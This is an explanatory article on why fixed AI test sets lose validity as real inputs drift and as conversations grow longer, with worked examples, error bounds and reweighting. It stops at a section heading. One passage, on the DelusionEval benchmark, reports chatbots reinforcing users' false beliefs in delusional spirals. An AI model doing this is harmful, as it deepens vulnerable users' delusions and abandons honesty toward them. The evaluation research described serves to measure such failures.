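# Fixed test sets and changing real-world inputs: how drift and long conversations undermine AI evaluations

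## What a fixed test set is and what can change after it is made

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. In the basic pattern described in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a tester gives the system an input and applies a grading rule to the output. The score is the share of outputs that pass across many inputs. Many evaluations of large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use a fixed test set, which is a collection of test cases that someone samples or writes once and then reuses unchanged.

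The inputs a system receives in use keep changing. Over months, new users arrive, products change and people find new tasks for the system. The input also changes within a conversation, because the model bases each reply on everything that came before, including its own earlier replies. A score from a fixed test set measures performance on the inputs in that set, and it may not hold for this month's inputs or for the twentieth message of a conversation.

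### How developers build a test set

Developers start by choosing a source of inputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures found in the bug tracker and support queue. Such a set is good for catching bugs but doesn't represent ordinary traffic well, because it leaves out whatever went well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar bias in safety tests across the industry, which mix invented prompts with real ones that testers picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Random sampling from real traffic avoids this bias, at least for the period sampled.

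The next part of a test set is the grading rule. Code can check whether a refund exists in a database. For free-form answers, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample. This guidance comes from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

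Then the developers freeze the set. From that point nobody adds, drops or rewrites a question, and every later run uses the same rule.

Consider a hypothetical online shop with a customer-support assistant. In March its developers draw 1,000 questions at random from the opening messages that customers sent that month. They write down the right answer to each, run the assistant once on every question, and get these results:

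| Topic | Questions in the test set | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 700 | 665 (95%) |
| Returns | 250 | 210 (84%) |
| Billing | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

### Why they freeze it

Suppose the shop tries a second model, and it answers 930 of the same questions correctly. Some of the gap between the two scores may be noise, because a model's output varies between runs, but none of it comes from one model getting easier questions. If the developers had collected a new set for each model, they could not have ruled out that one set was easier.

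Freezing a test set also catches regressions, which are things that used to work and have stopped working. Anthropic recommends keeping a suite of tasks that the system passes nearly 100% of the time and running it continuously, so that any drop points to a fault. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes the routine in practice. The company's engineers were building a filter for secret scanning, a service that looks for passwords and keys left in code by mistake. They reran their evaluation after every meaningful change, recorded the versions of the prompt, the model and the dataset, and changed one major variable at a time. They cut false alarms by 95% on the evaluated dataset, and treated this as grounds for starting an experiment with live traffic, not as proof of how the filter would behave in every production scenario.

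Older work on image recognition supports that caution. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) recounts a study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models kept the same ranking on the new sets, but their accuracy scores changed. A fixed test set can therefore be a better guide to which model is stronger than to how often either one will be right. Even the ranking is reliable only if all the models were trained on the same data, which is rarely true of chatbots from rival companies.

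*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws a related distinction. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The shop's 90% directly measures benchmark accuracy. The shop cares about the share of this month's customers who get a right answer, which is further removed from the test set. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argues more generally in *compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress "without certifying readiness".

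### Drift: covariate shift and concept shift

The shop's customers keep writing to the assistant after March. Their messages are part of its production inputs, meaning everything a deployed system receives in real use, including the conversation so far. The input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in a given period and user population. In March, roughly 70% of messages were about deliveries, 25% about returns and 5% about billing. Drift is a change over time in the input distribution, in the right answers, or in both.

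A little notation separates the cases. Write x for an input and y for its right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, the broadest term, as any change in the joint distribution of inputs x and right answers y. This distribution is the product of two factors, either of which can change: P(x), the distribution of inputs, and P(y | x), the probability that y is the right answer given the input x.

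Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to Shimodaira in 2000. Suppose the shop runs a campaign in June that brings in many first-time buyers, and billing questions rise from 5% of messages to 30%. The right answer to "Which cards do you accept?" is the same as it was in March. Every question in the test set is still fair, and its stored answer is still correct. But billing questions now make up too small a share of the test set, and billing is the topic on which the assistant does worst.

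Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input now has a different right answer. On 1 July the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. A customer asks whether shoes bought three weeks ago can be returned. The right answer was yes in March but is no in July. The frozen set still holds the March answer, so an assistant that knows the new policy fails the question and one that repeats the old policy passes. Reweighting the topics would correct for covariate shift, but concept shift requires somebody to find and rewrite the outdated answers, or to store something other than an answer. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) takes the second approach, storing a small program for each question that computes the right answer from live data when the test is run.

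Papers use different names for these changes. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists "virtual drift" as another name for covariate shift and "real drift" for concept shift, and notes that the two commonly occur together. *Shift Happens* uses "concept shift" more narrowly, for certain cases in which the overall mix of inputs or of answers stays constant. The wider sense is more useful for a support desk, where a new returns policy changes the answers and also prompts more people to ask.

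### What the model receives at turn 1 and at turn 20

Drift of this sort takes weeks or months. The other change happens inside a conversation. A turn is one user message and its reply. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, and it has one or more turns. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using software tools. The history is the earlier messages, replies and tool results that the model receives when it writes its next reply.

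In the standard arrangement, a chatbot's model keeps nothing between requests, so it must receive the earlier conversation again to use what a customer said five minutes ago. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers who build on Claude send the full conversation each time, and OpenAI describes its text-generation requests as independent and stateless. Both companies can store the conversation on their servers instead, but the earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI bills for it as input every time.

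For the shop's assistant the process runs as follows. At turn 1 the model receives the shop's standing instructions and the customer's first message, and writes a reply. At turn 2 it receives the instructions, the first message, its own first reply and the second message. By turn 20 the input holds the instructions, 20 customer messages and 19 earlier replies. Models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the instructions take 500 tokens, each customer message 50 and each reply 200, the input grows like this:

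| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Customer messages | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Earlier replies | 0 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Total tokens | 550 | 800 | 5,300 |
| Share written by the assistant | 0% | 25% | 72% |

At turn 20 of a conversation, most of the assistant's input is its own earlier replies. All 1,000 questions in the March test set are first-turn inputs, so none includes an earlier reply.

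Several things complicate what text the model actually receives at turn 20. If the assistant looks up orders in a database, the results also become part of the history, and they can be far longer than the messages. The total has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* states that some Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens and warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows. When a session gets too long, developers can have the model summarize the older turns, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes. At turn 20, a model may therefore have its own summary of turns 1 to 15 and the exact words of only the last few. Models also differ in whether the private reasoning behind earlier replies stays in the input.

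Because the history is only text that someone sends, the model need not have written the earlier replies in it. Anthropic tells developers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and testers often do. A model has its own history when it wrote the earlier replies, and a borrowed history when another model or an experimenter wrote them. This difference matters when interpreting test results.

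### Three claims that people run together

When users complain that an assistant has gone downhill, the complaint can mean different things, and each calls for a different check.

"The model got worse" means that the same inputs, under the same grading rule, now get worse replies. A fixed test set is the right tool for detecting this change. *GardenBench* (2026), a benchmark designed for daily use, cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% that June. A one-time test at release would have missed the drop. Replies can get worse even without a new model, and the International Network's guidance lists software bugs and changes to a provider's configuration among the reasons a model's behavior can deteriorate.

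"The inputs changed" is a claim about the customers and the world they ask about. The shop can check it without running the assistant, by comparing the topics in its March and July logs and reviewing its policy changes. A change in inputs doesn't by itself show whether quality rose or fell. If delivery questions had displaced billing questions, the assistant would have served customers better in July than in March.

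"The test no longer represents use" is about how well the test set matches production inputs. Drift can break the match, but a set can also match poorly from the day its makers freeze it. GitHub's engineers warn that a tidied dataset may be an easier problem than the one in production. The International Network recommends that a test of a customer-facing application approximate real use in its prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. The shop's set did not match the interaction style of real use even at the start, because real customers send follow-up messages.

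If the shop reruns its test in July and gets 900 out of 1,000 again, the result gives no sign that the model got worse. But customers now ask many more billing questions and the returns policy is new, so the test no longer represents how customers use the model. They may well be getting worse help even though the score hasn't changed.

Drift is different from two other faults, leaked test answers and saturated benchmarks. Leaked answers inflate a model's score because they were in its training data. Saturated benchmarks are too easy to tell good models apart. For example, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

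### The kinds of evidence

How much drift and long conversations matter in practice is an empirical question, and some kinds of evidence about it are stronger than others. Theory can establish the conditions under which a score carries over to new inputs, but not how often real traffic meets them. Usage logs provide partial evidence of that because they record what people ask and how it changes. However, logs seldom include correct answers, a weakness Anthropic also notes in production monitoring, so they are better evidence about inputs than about quality.

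Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. For example, an experimenter can give a model the same task in one message or across several, or change the conversation history while keeping the final question the same. Many of these experiments rely on a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, but real people may behave differently.

A replay gets closer to real use by giving a model the opening part of a recorded conversation and having it write the next reply. *DelusionEval* (2026), for instance, draws 589 distinct histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, conversations in which a chatbot reinforced their false beliefs. The histories in a replay are real, though the model being tested usually did not take part in them. If the replay stops after one reply, it cannot show what the user would have said next.

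Williams and colleagues use replays to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with the rate in real traffic after release. Of all the methods, this one comes closest to checking whether test results predict behavior in use, but it requires access to a company's production data. Reports of failures in use don't require that access, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that testing missed something. But these reports are sparse and come from people who chose to complain, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common a failure is.

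## What a test score guarantees, and for which inputs

A test score is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters shows how their whole country would vote, within a few percentage points, but it shows very little about how a neighboring country would vote. Similarly, a test score estimates performance on further inputs from the source that supplied the test cases, with a margin of error that can be calculated. Applying the score to other inputs requires extra assumptions.

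### The margin of error

Call the distribution that supplied the test cases P. The system's true error on P is the share of all such cases it would fail, and its measured error is the share of the n test cases it did fail. Suppose the developers drew the n cases independently from P, and nobody used them to train or tune the system. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits how often the two errors can be far apart:

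Pr(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 1,000, ε is 0.043, so the score lands within 4.3 percentage points of the true pass rate in at least 95% of random draws of 1,000 cases. The inequality is cautious because it holds for any true error. For scores near 90%, the usual bell-curve formula gives a margin of about ±1.9 points.

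Because the margin is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many cases. Scores for small groups are therefore much less certain than the overall score. The online shop's March test had only 50 billing questions, and the assistant got half of them right. Hoeffding's margin for 50 cases is ±19 points, so the shop can't tell whether its assistant handles one third or two thirds of billing questions correctly.

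When a system passes every test case, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its true failure rate. A system with failure rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of passing n independent cases, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. Passing 1,000 such cases therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

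All of these figures become less reliable when developers use the test questions to tune the assistant. Suppose the shop's developers write 20 versions of the assistant's instructions, run each on the same 1,000 questions and keep the one that scores highest. Its score is probably a little too high because of luck. A margin wide enough to cover all 20 versions at once is ±5.8 points, and even that assumes the developers wrote all 20 before they saw any scores.

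### What goes wrong when the inputs come from elsewhere

Now suppose the system's real inputs come from another distribution, Q. Hoeffding's inequality still implies that the measured error settles near its expected value as n grows. But that expected value is the error on P, and the developers want the error on Q. More test cases from P only give them a more precise estimate of the error on P.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, showed how to separate this problem from the others. Their new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets followed the original collection process as closely as possible. Write S for the old test set, S′ for the new one, and P and Q for the distributions behind them. The difference in a model's error splits into three parts:

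error on S − error on S′ = (error on S − error on P) + (error on P − error on Q) + (error on Q − error on S′)

| Part | What causes it |
|---|---|
| error on S − error on P | mainly tuning on the old test set |
| error on P − error on Q | a change in the inputs |
| error on Q − error on S′ | luck in sampling the new test set |

When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error could not explain the drop, because the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and a margin of error of at most about one point. Overfitting was also an unlikely cause. Researchers had spent years tuning models to the old test sets, so the latest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The remaining explanation was a change in the inputs. When the researchers built a test set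 from only the easiest images in their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test set. A slight, unintended difference in how people picked the images had lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

### How far the score can move

If P and Q are similar enough, the error can't change much. The usual measure of similarity in this argument is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. It equals 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. If each case has a loss between 0 and 1 (here 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure), and the right answers stay the same, then

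|error on P − error on Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

This is because the change in error is the sum over all inputs x of (q(x) − p(x)) · loss(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under P and Q. The sum is largest, and equals the total variation distance, when the system fails every input that has become more common and passes every input that has become rarer.

Real systems rarely fail in such an unlucky pattern, so the bound is loose. In a hypothetical example, developers test an office assistant on 800 short questions and 200 long tasks. Its users later shift toward long tasks, then begin asking it to edit spreadsheets, which the test never covered. The example assumes that the difficulty of each type of request does not change.

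| Type of request | Pass rate in the test | Share of the test | Share after first change | Share after second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 95% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Long tasks | 70% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Spreadsheet edits | unknown | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| **Overall pass rate** | | **90%** | **82.5%** | **66% to 86%** |

At the 50/50 mix, the total variation distance from the test is 0.3, so the bound allows any pass rate from 60% to 100%. The actual drop is 7.5 points, because 30% of the requests moved from a type with a 95% pass rate to one with a 70% pass rate (0.3 × 25 = 7.5).

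After spreadsheet edits arrive, the two familiar types contribute 38 and 28 points to the overall pass rate, or 66 in all. Spreadsheet edits add between 0 and 20 points, depending on how many the assistant passes, so the overall rate is between 66% and 86%. This range is narrower than the bound's 50% to 100% because it uses the separate pass rates for the two familiar types. Adding more short questions and long tasks to the test, however many, wouldn't narrow it further, because they don't measure how the assistant does on spreadsheet edits.

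Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a similar bound with an extra term for changes in the right answers. They use a distance twice as large as total variation, and they note that nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two batches of 1,000 customer messages from the same week would have almost no messages in common, so a simple comparison of frequencies would put them at nearly the maximum distance. They also note that the distance takes the worst case over every possible set of inputs, including sets that no realistic model's errors would match.

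Their alternative counts only the differences that a given class of models can detect. Developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best classifier in the class does no better than chance, the two samples are close by this measure. The estimate doesn't require right answers, so a company could compute it from its logs. But the resulting bound also includes the combined error, on old and new inputs, of the best single model for both, which the company can't measure without the right answers to the new inputs.

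### Reweighting the old test cases

When only the mix has changed, developers can often correct the score without new test cases. Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift proposed giving each example a weight equal to the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Shimodaira used these importance weights to fit models, but they also work for test scores. Averaging w(x) · loss(x) over P means summing p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · loss(x). The p(x) cancels, leaving the average loss over Q.

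For the office assistant at the 50/50 mix, each short question gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each long task a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The assistant passed 760 short questions, now worth 475, and 140 long tasks, now worth 350. That makes 825 out of 1,000, or 82.5%, which matches the table.

The correction makes the score less precise, because the score now depends heavily on 200 long tasks. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 cases give about as much precision as 640 fresh ones. The margin of error grows from about ±1.9 points to about ±3.3. If long tasks grew to 95% of use, the effective sample size would fall to about 221.

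Reweighting fails when a type was never in the test. For spreadsheet edits p(x) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there is no test case to reweight. A developer who overlooked this and reweighted only the familiar types would again get 82.5%, because those types are equally common after the second change. That figure is correct only if the assistant handles spreadsheets as well as it handles everything else on average. The true figure could be anywhere from 66% to 86%.

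Reweighting also fails under concept shift. Suppose a policy change reverses the right answers to a tenth of the short questions, spread evenly, and the assistant keeps giving its old replies. Its pass rate on short questions falls from 95% to about 85.5%, and its overall pass rate at the 50/50 mix is about 78%. The reweighted score stays at 82.5% because the test set still contains the old answers.

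Even in favorable cases, somebody has to choose the types. If this month's long tasks involve ten files where the old ones involved two, a weight for "long tasks" doesn't account for the change. Finer categories would show it, but each would contain fewer test cases, and some would be more likely to have none.

### Estimating accuracy without new answers

Usage logs seldom include right answers, so this month's accuracy usually can't be measured directly from them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can work out accuracy from the old test and the unlabeled log alone for every classifier and every kind of shift. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined only under an assumption about the shift that, combined with the old data and the new inputs, also determines the right answers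 to those inputs.

Suppose the online shop has a filter that flags a message as urgent whenever it contains the word "refund". In March, 200 of 1,000 messages were urgent, and all 200 contained the word. Another 200 contained it but were not urgent, so the filter flagged them wrongly and was 80% accurate. In July, 700 of 1,000 messages contain "refund", and nobody has checked which ones are urgent.

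Perhaps more customers have urgent problems. If 600 messages are urgent and all contain the word, and a quarter of the other 400 contain it as before, then 700 messages contain it in total. The filter is wrong about only 100 messages, and its accuracy has risen to 90%. Or perhaps people mention refunds more often, and a message with the word is still urgent half the time. Then the filter is wrong about 350 messages, and its accuracy has fallen to 65%. The July log looks the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a more general version of this example, in which any method that is right about one kind of shift must be wrong about the other.

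The covariate shift assumption settles this case because it rules out the wave of urgent problems. But Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift, even with another favorable assumption, is not enough to guarantee success in the related problem of training a model for new inputs. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training examples greatly helps on one task and seriously hurts on the other.

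These results rule out a universal method, but methods that work on many common shifts are still possible. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses the model's confidence in its own answers. Developers pick a confidence cutoff so that the share of test answers above it equals the measured accuracy. The share of answers to new inputs above the same cutoff is then the estimate of accuracy on those inputs. If 90% of answers were above the cutoff in the test and 80% are this month, the estimate is 80%. Across a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It would miss the shop's new returns policy, however, because an assistant that hasn't been updated would be as confident in the old answer as before.

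The dependable remedy is to grade some new cases, and even a few can greatly reduce the uncertainty if developers choose them well. Grading 100 randomly chosen spreadsheet edits would estimate the office assistant's pass rate on them to within ±13.6 points. Because these edits make up a fifth of requests, the uncertainty they add to the overall pass rate would shrink from 20 points to about 5. Fresh inputs also help with forecasting. Williams and colleagues predicted failure rates after release more accurately from recent ChatGPT traffic than from WildChat, a public collection of chats.

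### Equal scores can hide different models

Two systems with the same test score can react differently to the same shift in inputs, so the test is a poor basis for choosing between them.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated images.

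D'Amour and colleagues called the cause underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and the training process picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. The differences between them appear only when the inputs change. The researchers saw the same thing in models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Versions of the language model BERT, trained to judge how similar two sentences are, had nearly equal test scores but relied on gender stereotypes about occupations to very different degrees.

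These models are small and old by today's standards, and none of them is a chatbot. But the reasoning doesn't depend on their size, because a test can only show how models differ on the kinds of input it contains.

### When rankings survive a shift

A defender of fixed test sets can accept all this and still point out that many users of a score only want to know which model is better. If a shift lowers every model's score by ten points, their ranking stays the same.

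Whether this works depends on how well each model handles each type of request. Suppose a rival to the office assistant passes 90% of short questions and 82% of long tasks. On the original test it scores 88.4%, below the assistant's 90%. At the 50/50 mix it scores 86%, 3.5 points above the assistant. The rival leads whenever short questions make up less than about 71% of requests. A third model that passed 97% of short questions and 75% of long tasks would beat the original assistant at any mix of the two. So developers can check part of the risk by using the test to see whether the leader also leads on every type of request, though they can't check types that the test lacks.

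Older evidence from image recognition supports the defender of fixed test sets. In the study by Recht and colleagues, a model's old accuracy predicted its new accuracy almost perfectly. On ImageNet, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points. The few models near the top that changed rank had almost equal scores. The model that ranked first on the old test with 82.9% came third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth with 82.5% came first.

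Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity under larger shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models, and often found it. For satellite images, a straight line relating accuracy on pictures from 2002–2013 to accuracy on pictures from 2016–2018 explained 98% of the variation between models, after a standard rescaling of the scores. The pattern did not hold for breast cancer tissue, where models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on samples from a new one. Most of the models in these experiments also learned from the same training set, and on wildlife photos, models with prior training on ImageNet followed a different line from those without it.

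Rankings held up well in these studies, but D'Amour and colleagues found almost no relation between old and new scores. The main difference is how far apart the models' scores were. The ImageNet models in Recht and colleagues' study ranged from about 21% to 83%, while D'Amour's copies were within a fraction of a point of one another. A change of inputs tends to preserve large differences in ability but can easily erase tiny ones.

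In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through both the programming interface that developers use and the chat website. They ranked the systems by score on each interface and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation. The correlation averaged 0.52 over nine benchmarks. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%.

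Some of the reversals would matter to a buyer. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost 90.8% to 93.9% on the website. The questions were the same both times, but a website can add hidden instructions and other processing. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the website ran exactly the same models, so part of the difference between the API and website scores may come from a change of model.

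Whether model rankings hold also depends on how much the task changes. Rewording the questions is a mild change. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing six benchmarks lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their order. Rankings change more when the task itself is different. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 open models on four tests of common sense and on eight tasks that should require it. The common-sense scores helped predict which models would do well at tracking characters' false beliefs and at judging whether a story is physically possible, but were little use for predicting which would recognize sarcasm. Several of the eight tasks had 100 examples or fewer, so noise probably accounts for some of the mismatch.

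Rankings also disagree because models are unequally prepared for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers can legitimately train a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses, without any of its questions, and that this distorts comparisons with models that had less such practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Rankings that had contradicted one another then largely agreed, which is good evidence that the models have a stable order of underlying potential. This is less helpful to customers who will use a model without further training, and Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still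 useful for them.

A few studies compare test rankings with results outside the test, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes inside companies. For 89% of pairs of models, the one that did better on the benchmark also did better at forecasting real changes. The same five models led both rankings, but their order was less reliable. The model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real cases, where the scores from fourth to eighth place were very close. *DIAL* (2025) tested 14 chatbot configurations with several user simulators. For the best simulator, the correlation between the rate of problems in simulation and the rate with real users was 0.83.

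Such checks are rare, so *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues for making them the standard for judging leaderboards. They would measure how well a model's rank on the leaderboard predicts its rank on new cases. The easiest version sets aside a random part of the same benchmark and treats it as the new cases. Passing this version shows little, since the inputs haven't really changed, but the paper calls failing it "damning".

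A single leaderboard can also average over groups of users with different needs. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) groups head-to-head model comparisons by language and type of task. One model's advantage over another is often much clearer within these groups than in groups formed at random or by hour of the day. A company whose new customers write in Turkish may therefore need a different model, even if the global ranking hasn't changed.

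Nearly all of this evidence concerns inputs that are the same for every model. In an open-ended conversation, only the first message can be the same for every model. Later messages depend partly on the model's replies and, according to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), on the interface and the user's workflow. The paper allows that a tightly bounded workflow may have an input distribution that developers can defend with evidence. In other workflows, two models that begin with the same question can soon receive different inputs, so each model has its own input distribution Q, which depends on how that model behaves.

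## Why late turns of a conversation are missing from test sets

A developer building a test set of tenth turns has to choose whose replies to use for the first nine, and the model being tested would usually have replied differently.

### The probability of a history

Call the user's messages u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and the model's replies r₁, r₂, r₃. When the model writes reply t, it receives hₜ, which holds every message up to uₜ and every reply up to rₜ₋₁. Write U for the probability that the user sends a particular message and M for the probability that the model gives a particular reply. The probability of a history at turn 3 is

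P(h₃) = U(u₁) · M(r₁ | h₁) · U(u₂ | h₁, r₁) · M(r₂ | h₂) · U(u₃ | h₂, r₂)

At turn t the product has t factors for the user's choices and t − 1 for the model's replies:

P(hₜ) = [U(u₁) · … · U(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)] × [M(r₁ | h₁) · … · M(rₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁)]

At turn 1 the second bracket is empty, so the input doesn't depend on the model. From turn 2 onward, changing the model changes M and therefore the distribution of inputs, even if users would respond to any given conversation as before.

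Suppose customers of the online shop ask whether they can return a pair of shoes. The old model asks for the order number in 80% of these conversations and states the returns policy in the other 20%. The new model asks for the order number in 20% and states the policy in 80%. With either model, 90% of customers send an order number when asked for one, and 10% send one after being told the policy. So 74% of second messages contain an order number with the old model (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), but only 26% do with the new one. Although the customers' habits haven't changed, a test set of second messages from the old logs would contain almost three times as many order numbers as the same number of second messages sent to the new model.

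Reweighting the old logs helps only for a few turns. The probabilities of the user's messages are the same for both models and cancel, so the weight of a history is the product of the ratios M(new) / M(old) for all the replies in it. Suppose there are only two kinds of reply. If the old model splits 80/20 between them and the new model 20/80 at each of the first five replies, 1,000 logged conversations give about as much information at turn 6 as 3 fresh ones. The loss is smaller for models that differ less, and with splits of 60/40 and 50/50 the same 1,000 are equivalent to about 815. If replies must instead match word for word, two models rarely give the same long reply, and then the old logs contain nothing to reweight.

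### How one mistake can lead to more

Researchers who train machines to copy human experts met this problem long before chatbots. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trace it to work on self-driving from 1989. They give the example of a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. The driver's last action predicts the next one very well, because someone who is braking usually keeps braking. A car that learns to repeat the last action scores well on recordings, but on the road one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another, and the car stays stopped.

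In this kind of training, called imitation learning, a program (the learner) tries to choose the same action as a demonstrator in each situation, or state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly an ordinary accuracy test can mislead here. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the states that the demonstrator visited, and let T be the number of steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Their theorem is

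learner's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

If the learner kept meeting the demonstrator's states whatever it did, it would make only Tε mistakes on average.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it is lost from then on and pays the full cost of that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps. There are T places where the first mistake can fall, each has a probability of at most ε, and each costs at most T steps, so the total is at most T²ε. For an error rate of 1%, the figures are:

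| Steps (T) | Expected mistakes if the states don't change (Tε) | Expected cost if the first mistake ruins everything after it | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Accuracy measured on the demonstrator's states would be 99% in every row. At 100 steps the bound equals the number of steps, so it no longer rules anything out.

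The theorem describes a worst case. It counts any departure from the demonstrator's action as a mistake, and it assumes nothing about how the learner behaves in states the demonstrator never reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do show quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

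One such assumption is that mistakes are recoverable. Suppose ε is the learner's error rate on the states it visits itself, and no single mistake adds more than u to the total cost. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. If recovering from a mistake takes three steps, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3 to the total cost. If a single mistake can add as much as T, the bound becomes T²ε, which is quadratic in T again. A test on the demonstrator's states doesn't measure this ε. To measure it, somebody has to let the learner act and grade what it does in the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues used the same idea in their training method, DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels the right action in each state it reaches, and the learner trains on those labels too.

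### The simpler model of independent errors

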